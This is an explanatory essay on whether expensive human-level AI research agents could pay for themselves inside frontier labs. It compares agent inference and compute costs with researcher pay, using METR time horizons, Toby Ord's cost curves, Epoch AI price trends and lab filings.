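# When expensive AI systems pay for themselves as researchers inside frontier AI labs

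## What does it mean for an AI system to pay its way as a researcher?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people to invent and test improvements to those models, and they now give part of that work to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human-level system, meaning one that could do all of a skilled AI researcher's tasks to the same standard, would go well beyond that.

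Nobody knows what the first such system will cost to run, but there is a decent argument that it could be expensive. Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power or by letting it compute for longer on each problem. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out that a human-level system may well cost much less than human labour from its first day if the gains come from training. But if they come from longer computation on each problem, every tenfold increase in that computation can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord thinks there may be an initial period in which human-level systems cost more than the people who could do the same work.

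Most firms would have no use for a system like that. An insurer that can hire a clerk won't pay ten times the clerk's wage for a machine that does the clerk's job. A frontier lab might gladly run ten copies anyway, because an hour of good research can be worth far more to the lab than it pays the researcher for that hour. (Ord concedes that "human-level" is an awkward idea, since AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. He suggests taking one job at a time and comparing the system's cost with the wage for that job, which is roughly what follows for the job of AI researcher.)

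### What a lab buys, and what a researcher does with it

A lab that wants better models spends money on researchers, experiments, and increasingly on running AI systems that help with both. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts the same three costs (human labour, experiment compute and tokens) when it compares human and AI researchers (METR, 2026).

Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay by the token. The list price they pay is called the API price. Inference means running a trained model to produce tokens, and its cost to the lab differs from the API price. Experiment compute is the chip time used to test ideas, for example by training a small model with an altered recipe to see whether it learns faster.

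Compute is a very large part of the budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went into training, research and internal use of Anthropic's own model, Claude. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September. That works out to more than $1.1 million per employee in six months for training, research and internal use. The figure per researcher must be a good deal higher, since the headcount includes lawyers and sales staff.

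In an ordinary week, a researcher proposes a change, writes the code to try it, starts and watches a run, analyses the results, and decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test or try it at larger scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides the job more finely in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which lists over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running" includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping customer-facing models online. OpenAI describes the research process as a loop in which a failure at any step can delay the rest.

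A researcher's work varies from hour to hour. The same salary covers fixing broken code and choosing the next big training run, but a mistake in choosing the run can waste far more chips. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of AI into Epoch AI's categories and found that use had grown in all of them between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text that the systems produced.

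### An hour of running and an hour of work

These systems are agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Each copy running its own task is called an instance. Like hours, "one AI researcher" is an imprecise unit, because a lab can start as many instances as it has chips for.

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour of clock time. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person would do in an hour, however long the agent takes to do it. If an agent that costs $100 an hour to run takes two hours to finish a task that would take a skilled person eight, the lab pays $200 for eight hours' worth of work, or $25 per human-equivalent hour. If another agent at the same hourly rate needs sixteen hours of trial and error to get the same result, the work costs $200 per human-equivalent hour, eight times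 as much. Reliability also affects the cost. If the faster agent succeeds only half the time and its failures are worthless, its cost doubles to $50 per human-equivalent hour, not counting the time people spend telling the failures from the successes.

Those figures are invented, but real ones can cause the same confusion. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, and rightly warns that it measures how long the agents ran, which doesn't show that they did three days of research for each day a person did. The agents' work also took up people's time. In its own analysis of the preceding six months, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least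 one human intervention.

The best-known measure of agents uses human time for this reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times. A horizon of eight hours therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, rather than how long the model takes. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

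Converting time horizons into money requires knowing whose hours they measure. METR's human experts started the tasks without prior context, much like a new hire or a freelancer. A researcher who has worked on a lab's own code for two years would often need less time, so eight hours of work by METR's measure may replace only a few of that researcher's hours. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning a hundred instances that can each manage an hour's work are not a substitute for someone who can carry a project for three weeks. METR can't yet measure horizons that long reliably. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

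### Cheaper, worth it, or the best use of the chips

An AI researcher can "pay for itself" in at least three senses, and it can do so in one sense but not another.

Under the most familiar test, replacement, an AI agent pays its way if it does a person's work for less than the person costs. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, came close to applying this test when he told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, but he was stating a preference rather than comparing prices. Ord has looked at how the cost comparison changes over time. If the length of tasks that agents can complete triples each year, and the cost of completing them also triples, agents stay at the same multiple of human cost. If costs grow faster, the most advanced agents become less competitive with people even while their time horizons lengthen. METR's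 version of the test is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. Above that budget, the human achieves more for the same spending.

The replacement test is decisive only if the lab can always hire another equally good person at the going rate. If it can, it has no reason to pay $600 for an hour of work it could get for $200, however valuable the work is. But if the lab can't hire someone, because few people have the skill or because a new researcher takes months to find and train, the work won't get done without the agent. In that case, a researcher's pay is the wrong thing to compare the agent's cost with.

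In that case, the lab needs the added-value test. The agent passes if its extra work is worth more than everything the lab spends to get it, including inference, the experiments the agent runs, and the time of the people who check its results. The break-even price is the highest inference cost per human-equivalent hour at which the agent still passes. It can be far above anyone's salary, or below human salaries if much of what the agent produces is of little use.

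Under the best-use test, an agent's work has to be worth more than the opportunity cost of its chips, meaning the value of whatever else the lab could have done with them. This matters most when chips are scarce. Anthropic's filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the filing, customer demand consistently exceeds supply. The company has to buy capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and short-term extra capacity typically costs more per unit. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion of revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to an internal agent might therefore forgo several dollars of sales. The exact amount is uncertain because $7 is an average, and the next customer could be worth less than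 the typical one. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust any calculation that prices a lab's own agents at hardware cost alone.

Other research also needs the chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, and the chips assigned to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of that drop. An agent that occupies chips in a lab like this is therefore probably displacing someone's experiment, even when no customer is waiting.

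In a made-up example, a researcher costs the lab $200 an hour, an agent doing the same work costs $600, the work is worth $1,000, and the chips would have earned $1,500 from customers. The agent fails the replacement test because it costs more than the researcher, and passes the added-value test because the work is worth more than the agent costs. The lab should still sell the capacity, since customers would pay more than the work is worth. If customers would pay only $700, the lab should run the agent. The best-use test becomes part of the added-value test if the lab charges itself what the chips could have earned elsewhere, which is the cleaner way to do the accounts. But it is often unclear which cost a report uses, so it helps to keep the tests separate.

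### Ten copies or a million

Much of the discussion of human-level AI assumes an enormous AI workforce. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If the copies are cheap to run, their profits can fund more chips, which run more copies. High inference costs weaken this loop. If a system needs a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only one percent as many copies, and each copy makes less profit.

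A lab can afford a handful of copies at almost any price. Suppose an instance costs $1,000 an hour. Running ten of them day and night for six months would cost about $44 million, which is under one percent of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic put into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A million instances at that price would cost nearly $9 trillion a year. Because they run day and night, ten instances also work 1,680 hours a week, as many as 42 people on a forty-hour week. If each agent-hour yields four human-equivalent hours, as in the first example above, they do the work of 168 people.

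The number of copies also affects what work they do. A million copies have to take whatever work there is, and most of it is ordinary, so each must cost less than ordinary work is worth. A lab with ten copies can give them only its most valuable tasks, and can spend more on some tasks than on others. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. By contrast, a bigger training run makes every later use more expensive.

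Another reason the first copies are worth more than later ones is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. METR calls this the apple-picking model and uses it to explain why an agent that beats a human on a $1,000 budget might not produce twice the gain when run twice. In this model, the first run finds most of the improvements the agent can find and the second run finds few more, while people go on finding the kinds it misses. Agents therefore do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. A true human-level system would have fewer such blind spots, but copies of one model are likely to share any that remain.

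The argument for a handful of copies is weakened by the fact that a lab's best people are presumably working on its most valuable problems already. Ten more workers of equal skill would take on the first problems that nobody has had time for, or free a senior researcher for something better, so the lab gains only the value of work that would otherwise have gone undone. If that value drops off quickly, even the first expensive copy may not be worth its cost. But if the lab has a long backlog of good ideas and too few people to try them, the tenth copy could be worth nearly as much as the first.

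## How much does an hour of AI research work cost, now and at human level?

The bill for an agent starts with a count of tokens. Developers charge one price for the input tokens a model reads, such as instructions, code and the results of its last command. They charge a higher price for the output tokens it writes, which include its reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* gives a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens in an hour and writes half a million. The agent-hour then costs

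(2 × $4) + (0.5 × $20) = $18

If the agent gets through four hours of a skilled person's work in that time, the lab pays $4.50 per human-equivalent hour. If it gets through only fifteen minutes' worth, the lab pays $72. (None of this includes the experiments the agent runs, which cost extra.)

The prices in that sum are public, but the token counts are guesses, and real ones vary enormously. Quartz (2026) cites researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, who found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. Much of this is rereading, because the model needs the whole history of the task at every step. Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents a chip can serve assumes a history of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site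 ixbt.com. At $4 per million tokens, reading that history once costs about $1.05. For an agent that takes a hundred steps in an hour, rereading alone would cost $105.

Providers avoid most of that cost by caching, which means keeping the processed history in memory and charging less for reusing it. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the hundred rereadings cost $10.50. They would raise the cost of the agent-hour from $18 to $28.50, assuming the 2 million input tokens in the example were all new material. Caching is now normal, so the total number of tokens agents use is a poor guide to what they cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85 percent of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, come from cached prompts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report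 in *AgentX* that over 95 percent of the history in their coding benchmark came from the cache.

Epoch AI's work on the future supply of agents allows a rough check on the $18. *The finances of AI* estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of those agents, running all year, would log between 58 and 300 billion agent-hours. Dividing the revenue by the hours gives between $9 and $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together. The $18 falls within this wide range.

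### What the same hour costs the lab

A lab running its own model pays for chips, electricity and buildings instead of the API price. Anthropic averages nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving cost, so the $18 hour in the example would cost the company about $2.60 to run, though the figure for any one model could be quite different.

Even the $2.60 is mostly money a lab has already committed. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the upfront investment comes to $7.6 billion a year, so operating costs are only about a tenth of the annual total. If a lab's own chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, running the agent on them might add less than 30 cents an hour.

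If a customer is waiting for the capacity, however, the opportunity cost is close to the full $18, minus the cost of winning and supporting that customer. The opportunity cost could also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a compute shortage is likely soon, particularly for processing the long histories that agents work with, and that it would raise the price of access to the most capable models.

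Better hardware lowers the running cost but not necessarily the opportunity cost. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's AI chips could serve 4.6 times as many agents in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, mostly because of Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but in a test with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should bring a further gain of about 2.2 times. If demand for agents grows faster than capacity, a lab's cost per agent-hour can fall while that hour's value to customers rises.

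API prices are the better default for the rest of the calculation because outsiders can see them and they approximate the opportunity cost when chips are scarce.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

The $18 example assumes a figure for how much work the agent gets done, which is the hardest part to know. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tries to estimate it from METR's tests. He takes a task at a model's 50% time horizon and divides the cost of running the model on it by the time the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of about two hours, so its hourly cost is half the cost of running it on a two-hour task.

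Ord used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Human engineers appear on it as a nearly straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR wants to know the best a model can do and so lets it run until performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that.

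If C is the money spent on a task and H is the horizon, the length of task the model can manage at that spending, then the hourly cost is C/H. Ord's "sweet spot" is the point on a model's curve where C/H is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point, but less than doubles it afterward. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve's slope at the sweet spot is 1.

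Ord also marks a "saturation point", where the slope has dropped to a tenth, so 10 percent more money buys only 1 percent more task length. He admits that a tenth is arbitrary. Adding one more hour to the task length costs the average cost per hour (C/H) divided by the slope, so at saturation the extra hour costs ten times the average hour.

| Worker | Where on its curve | Dollars per human-equivalent hour |
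|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | At best | 120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | 13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | 13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | 120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | 40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | 350 |

Whether a model is worth its cost depends on the task. GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, which is about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On a task as long as its full time horizon, o3 costs $525 and fails half the time, while a human engineer would charge $180.

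Ord didn't fully trust the OpenAI figures because METR had estimated them from the costs of an earlier model, o1. He thought the true costs could be several times lower. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest is smaller on a later METR chart that compares models by tokens instead of dollars, which supports his view. The ends of some curves are also unreliable. A few models didn't submit an answer until their budget had almost run out, so they may have been improving while their curve looked flat.

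All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shouldn't be read as a current price list. The curves probably still have the same shape, with a cheap stretch followed by a steep one. A lab pays very little per hour of work if it keeps its agents on the cheap stretch, but it can pay more than a person would cost if it pushes them to the limit of their ability.

### Are the best agents getting more expensive?

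Ord found that, among the models on the chart, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it seems weaker than that. He had only a handful of models, from several companies, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. Grok 4, one of the newest, tied with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the cheapest. The pattern also depends heavily on OpenAI's models, whose prices Ord himself doubted.

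*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that an agent's bill can grow because it does bigger jobs, even if its hourly cost stays the same. Going from $10 for a one-hour task to $80 for an eight-hour task leaves the hourly cost unchanged, while going to $400 raises it fivefold. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but that some advances, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did depend on much heavier spending relative to human cost. The curves in the piece are invented for illustration, so they don't show how much hourly costs have actually changed.

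In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from late September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that METR was capping its agents at around 8 million tokens per task. He thought that, for METR's longer tasks, this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a person with the relevant expertise. At Opus 5.5's list price, 8 million tokens would cost $32 if they were all input and $160 if they were all output. For a task that takes a person eight hours, that is $4 to $20 per human-equivalent hour, which is consistent with $12, a tenth of the engineer's $120 hourly cost.

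Task length partly explains how Rein's tenfold saving and Ord's $350 can both come from METR. An agent that used all 8 million tokens on a 1.5-hour task would cost $21 to $107 per human-equivalent hour, because the same budget would cover far less work. The doubtful OpenAI prices probably explain some of the rest. Rein also said he didn't know the exact costs, and he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra computation. He and Ord therefore disagree more about costs in 2025 than about where costs are heading.

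Ord also expects agents to be expensive because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model compute 100 times longer per question raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in training therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in computing per question, so matching the gain from 100 times more computing per question would take about 10,000 times more training. If that holds generally, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make use of longer outputs, and whoever runs the model pays for those longer outputs each time.

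Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps. But it finds the 10,000 figure hard to rely on because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there are only a few data points, and better training methods can more than double the slope. Its main reply is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very quickly. On the FrontierMath benchmark, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 charges more per token, so the saving was only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year.

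In later measurements, costs fell even faster. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. Coding costs also seem to be falling quickly, but the rate is hard to estimate. In *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, the halving time for one coding benchmark varies more than twofold with the statistical method.

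Ord asked what the best available agent costs on the hardest tasks it can do, while these price studies measure how the price of a given level of ability changes after a system first reaches it, so the two are compatible. Ord's question would matter when a lab bought the first human-level system, and Epoch AI's would matter after that. The studies also rely largely on short questions with checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. The price of a research agent that must recover from its own mistakes over several days may not fall nearly as fast.

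The price of a new level of AI ability falls fastest right after its debut, by about 66 percent in a quarter on average, and slows to 32 percent a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman suggest (but didn't test) that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If they're right, part of the early fall is shrinking profit, and the developer's own running cost falls more slowly than the price. From the start, the developer could also have run the model for less than it charged customers, not counting the premium it would forgo by using the chips itself.

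It is still unclear whether frontier agents are getting more expensive per hour of work, and the evidence that they are is thin. Xataka reports a small piece of evidence against it. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5 did and matches the company's more powerful Fable 5.1 on many tasks. But that lower price is per token, and a model that uses three times as many tokens per task can cancel out the savings.

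### Estimating the first human-level system

None of this data covers a system that can do a skilled researcher's whole job. We can guess what such a system would cost in at least three ways, each with a different weakness.

**Extending the cost curves.** Suppose an AI system costs $5 per human-equivalent hour, close to the $4.50 in the opening example, on 16-hour tasks, which are about the longest METR can measure reliably. A researcher also has to carry out projects that last a month, or about 160 working hours. If a better model stays on the straight part of its curve up to that length, the work still costs $5 an hour, or $800 for the month. If the curve has started to flatten, the cost climbs steeply. In a Redwood Research example for work that is easy to check, doubling the task length takes eight times the computation, so total cost grows with the cube of the length and hourly cost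 with the square. A task ten times as long would then cost 100 times as much per hour, or $500 an hour and $80,000 for the month.

The difference between $5 and $500 depends entirely on where the straight part of the curve ends, and nobody has measured curves for tasks that long. The method also treats human-level research as a longer version of METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Someone who spends a month on research has to be able to notice in the second week that the question was a bad one. It isn't obvious that any amount of spending on extra tokens would give an AI that ability.

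Joe Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly that many and rents for about $2 an hour, so an hour of human-level thought would cost about $2. Carlsmith also took seriously a figure of 10^17 operations a second, which would require a hundred H100s and cost about $200 an hour.

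The main omission from these figures is software inefficiency, since they assume a program that uses computation as well as the brain does. The first human-level system could easily need a hundred times more computation for the same work. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed when they run large models, because they spend much of the time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI's comparison shows how much this can matter, since the GB300's eightfold lead over the H200 in serving agents is much larger than its lead in raw 8-bit arithmetic. Other factors point to a lower cost, because newer chips do more work per dollar than an H100 and a rental price already includes the owner's profit.

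Some forecasters have expected much lower costs than either figure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing resources to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. For a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, that works out to between one and two cents per hour of human-speed thought. But these systems would come after a period of rapid efficiency gains and run mostly on specialised chips, so the forecast is a better guide to what human-level work might eventually cost than to what the first copy would cost.

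Results on ARC-AGI-1 are a precedent for a steep fall in the cost of AI work. The test is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy and that AI systems failed at for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on it in a setting that used an enormous amount of computation. François Chollet, who created the test, estimated the cost at about $3,000 per task. By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task, a nearly 6,000-fold drop in cost. If a person needs five minutes for such a puzzle, the cost per human-equivalent hour fell from about $36,000 to about $6.

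This is the best evidence that a first success can be extremely expensive. It's a slightly unfair example, though, because OpenAI was demonstrating what o3 could do and had little reason to economise on a few hundred puzzles. A lab that wants research done every day would more likely wait for a cheaper version, or save the expensive setting for a few problems. Puzzles with one right answer also suit brute force, since a system can try many solutions and keep the one that fits the examples. Much research can't be checked this way, or can be checked only by running an expensive experiment.

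### Three prices to carry forward

Estimates run from a few dollars to tens of thousands of dollars per human-equivalent hour, which is too wide a range to use directly. Three API prices, $20, $200 and $2,000 an hour, serve as reference points for the part of the range that matters for a lab's decision. At Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving cost, the compute would cost the lab about a seventh as much.

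At **$20** per hour of human-level work, an agent that does four hours of work in an hour would cost $80 to run, about four and a half times the $18 in the opening example. This price assumes that a human-level system will resemble today's agents, with most of the improvement coming from training, and will read and write somewhat more than they do. It also assumes that the system will try few approaches that fail, and that its cost will grow in line with the length of the task, as on the straight part of METR's curves. Rein's figures and current list prices both fit these assumptions, so $20 is a reasonable central guess if progress continues roughly as it has.

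**At $200**, the same agent would cost $800 an hour, or about 44 times the example. That could happen if the system has to explore dozens of approaches in parallel and then compare them, if the underlying model is much larger and each token costs several times more, or if a month-long project pushes the agent some way onto the flat part of its curve. The upper brain estimate gives the same figure, probably by coincidence. At $200, the agent costs more per hour than METR's $120 engineer, so a lab could no longer assume that the agent is cheaper.

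**At $2,000**, the agent-hour costs $8,000, which buys more than 400 times the tokens in the example. The lab would have to be reaching human level much as OpenAI did with o3, by making hundreds of attempts with a model that isn't quite good enough on its own. It would need a reliable way to pick out the good attempts, or the extra spending would be wasted. It would also have to be impatient enough to pay this price rather than wait, because the price would probably fall quickly. At the five- to tenfold annual decline that Epoch AI estimates, $2,000 would become $200 to $400 within a year. If the price fell 66 percent in three months, as prices did after earlier debuts, the same work would then cost about $680.

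## What does a human researcher cost, and what is their work worth?

An AI system that costs $200 per human-equivalent hour would cost more than some researchers and far less than others. When METR compares people with agents, it values the people's time at $150 an hour, or a salary of $300,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year. METR considers this reasonable starting pay for a junior AI researcher.

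OpenAI's average is much higher because the company gives its staff so much stock. In 2025 it granted about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, according to the Wall Street Journal figures in Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). That is about $750 an hour before salary. Salaries for many roles start above $200,000, which adds at least another $100 an hour.

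For the highest-paid researchers, Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a ballpark figure of more than $30 million a year, or $15,000 an hour, based on news reports. Some offers have reportedly been higher. In *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, the Korean reporter 이 describes a Meta package of over $200 million, spread over several years, for the head of Apple's AI models team. If "several" means four, that is $25,000 an hour. The best-known and least reliable figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. People at Meta called this exaggerated, and one researcher who made the move said he hadn't received one.

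| Pay | Dollars per year | Dollars per hour, at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc at a university | 50,000 | 25 |
| Junior AI researcher, salary only | 300,000 | 150 |
| OpenAI average in 2025, stock only | 1.5 million | 750 |
| OpenAI's British staff in 2025, wages, stock and benefits | 3.1 million | 1,550 |
| A few star researchers | 30 million and up | 15,000 and up |

The British figure is the most complete, because it comes from filed accounts. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 people. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) gives the average per person as about $1.06 million in wages and $2 million in stock. This may understate researchers' pay, because London also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams, who presumably earn less.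 But the workforce doubled during the year, and large grants to new arrivals may have raised the average.

### What the hourly rates leave out

The loaded hourly cost of a researcher includes salary, bonus, stock and overheads. METR's $150 covers only salary, and OpenAI's $750 covers only stock. Adding the minimum salary brings OpenAI's average to about $850 an hour, but that still excludes bonuses and benefits, and it includes people who do no research. A typical OpenAI researcher probably costs more than $850 an hour, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

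Ordinary overheads seem to matter less. According to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), OpenAI's British subsidiary had revenue of £293 million, presumably nearly all from its American parent, and a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million. That leaves about £261 million of costs, £258 million of which went on staff. The parent must be paying for the computing, and perhaps for much else, but offices and pensions clearly cost very little compared with stock.

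Stock is hard to count because its value changes. Companies generally book an award at its value on the grant date. If the share price then rises, the employee gains and the other shareholders give up more, but the booked cost stays the same. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. Ignoring dilution, a $1.5 million grant made in October would have been worth about $2.6 million by March, raising the hourly figure from $750 to nearly $1,300. For a lab choosing between a new hire and an agent, the right value is the one on the day of the offer, because that is what the lab expects to give up.

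Accounting rules can also delay when a company records the cost of stock pay. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of it in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That figure excludes a large class of awards that Anthropic will start to expense only when it goes public. It expects those awards to add $23.7 billion over a weighted average of 2.1 years, on top of a $2.9 billion catch-up charge. Spread over that period and divided among the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, the $23.7 billion comes very roughly to $2 million per person per year, or $1,000 an hour, so OpenAI's pay is not an outlier.

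The number of hours worked is also a guess. A researcher who works 3,000 hours a year instead of 2,000 costs a third less per hour. Infobae converts the British figures to $1,340 an hour rather than $1,550, which implies a working year of about 2,300 hours.

### The superstar effect

None of these rates measures what a researcher produces. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that staff at the AI lab DeepMind cost about $345,000 each when Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI's average stock grant alone is now more than four times that, probably because the companies that hire AI researchers have far more money at stake in the results, rather than because the researchers have become four times as good.

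Pay differences between researchers can be just as misleading. Epoch AI says superstars at frontier labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc. It thinks that being ten or a hundred times better is a very incomplete explanation for these gaps, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

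The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a big market and a buyer can't replace one excellent worker with several slightly worse ones. Recorded music meets both conditions, since a song can reach any number of listeners and two decent songs don't make up for the one a listener wanted. Plumbing fails the first, because a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. American wage data fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

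AI research seems to meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and a handful of models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Labs also have too few chips to test every idea, so knowing which experiments are worth running is valuable.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

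Suppose each insight in the example is worth $50 million a year to the lab. The star is then worth $50 million a year more than the very good researcher, despite being only one and a half times as productive. A second very good researcher would add nothing. How much of the $50 million the star receives in pay depends on whether another lab is bidding.

Suppose the lab could copy the star. If it employs only the very good researcher, the first copy adds the third insight and earns the lab $50 million. The second copy gets the same three insights from the same ten experiments, so it adds nothing. A lab that already employs the star gains nothing even from the first copy, unless it has more experiments to run or other work to hand over. So a salary of $15,000 an hour is poor evidence that ten copies would be worth $150,000 an hour.

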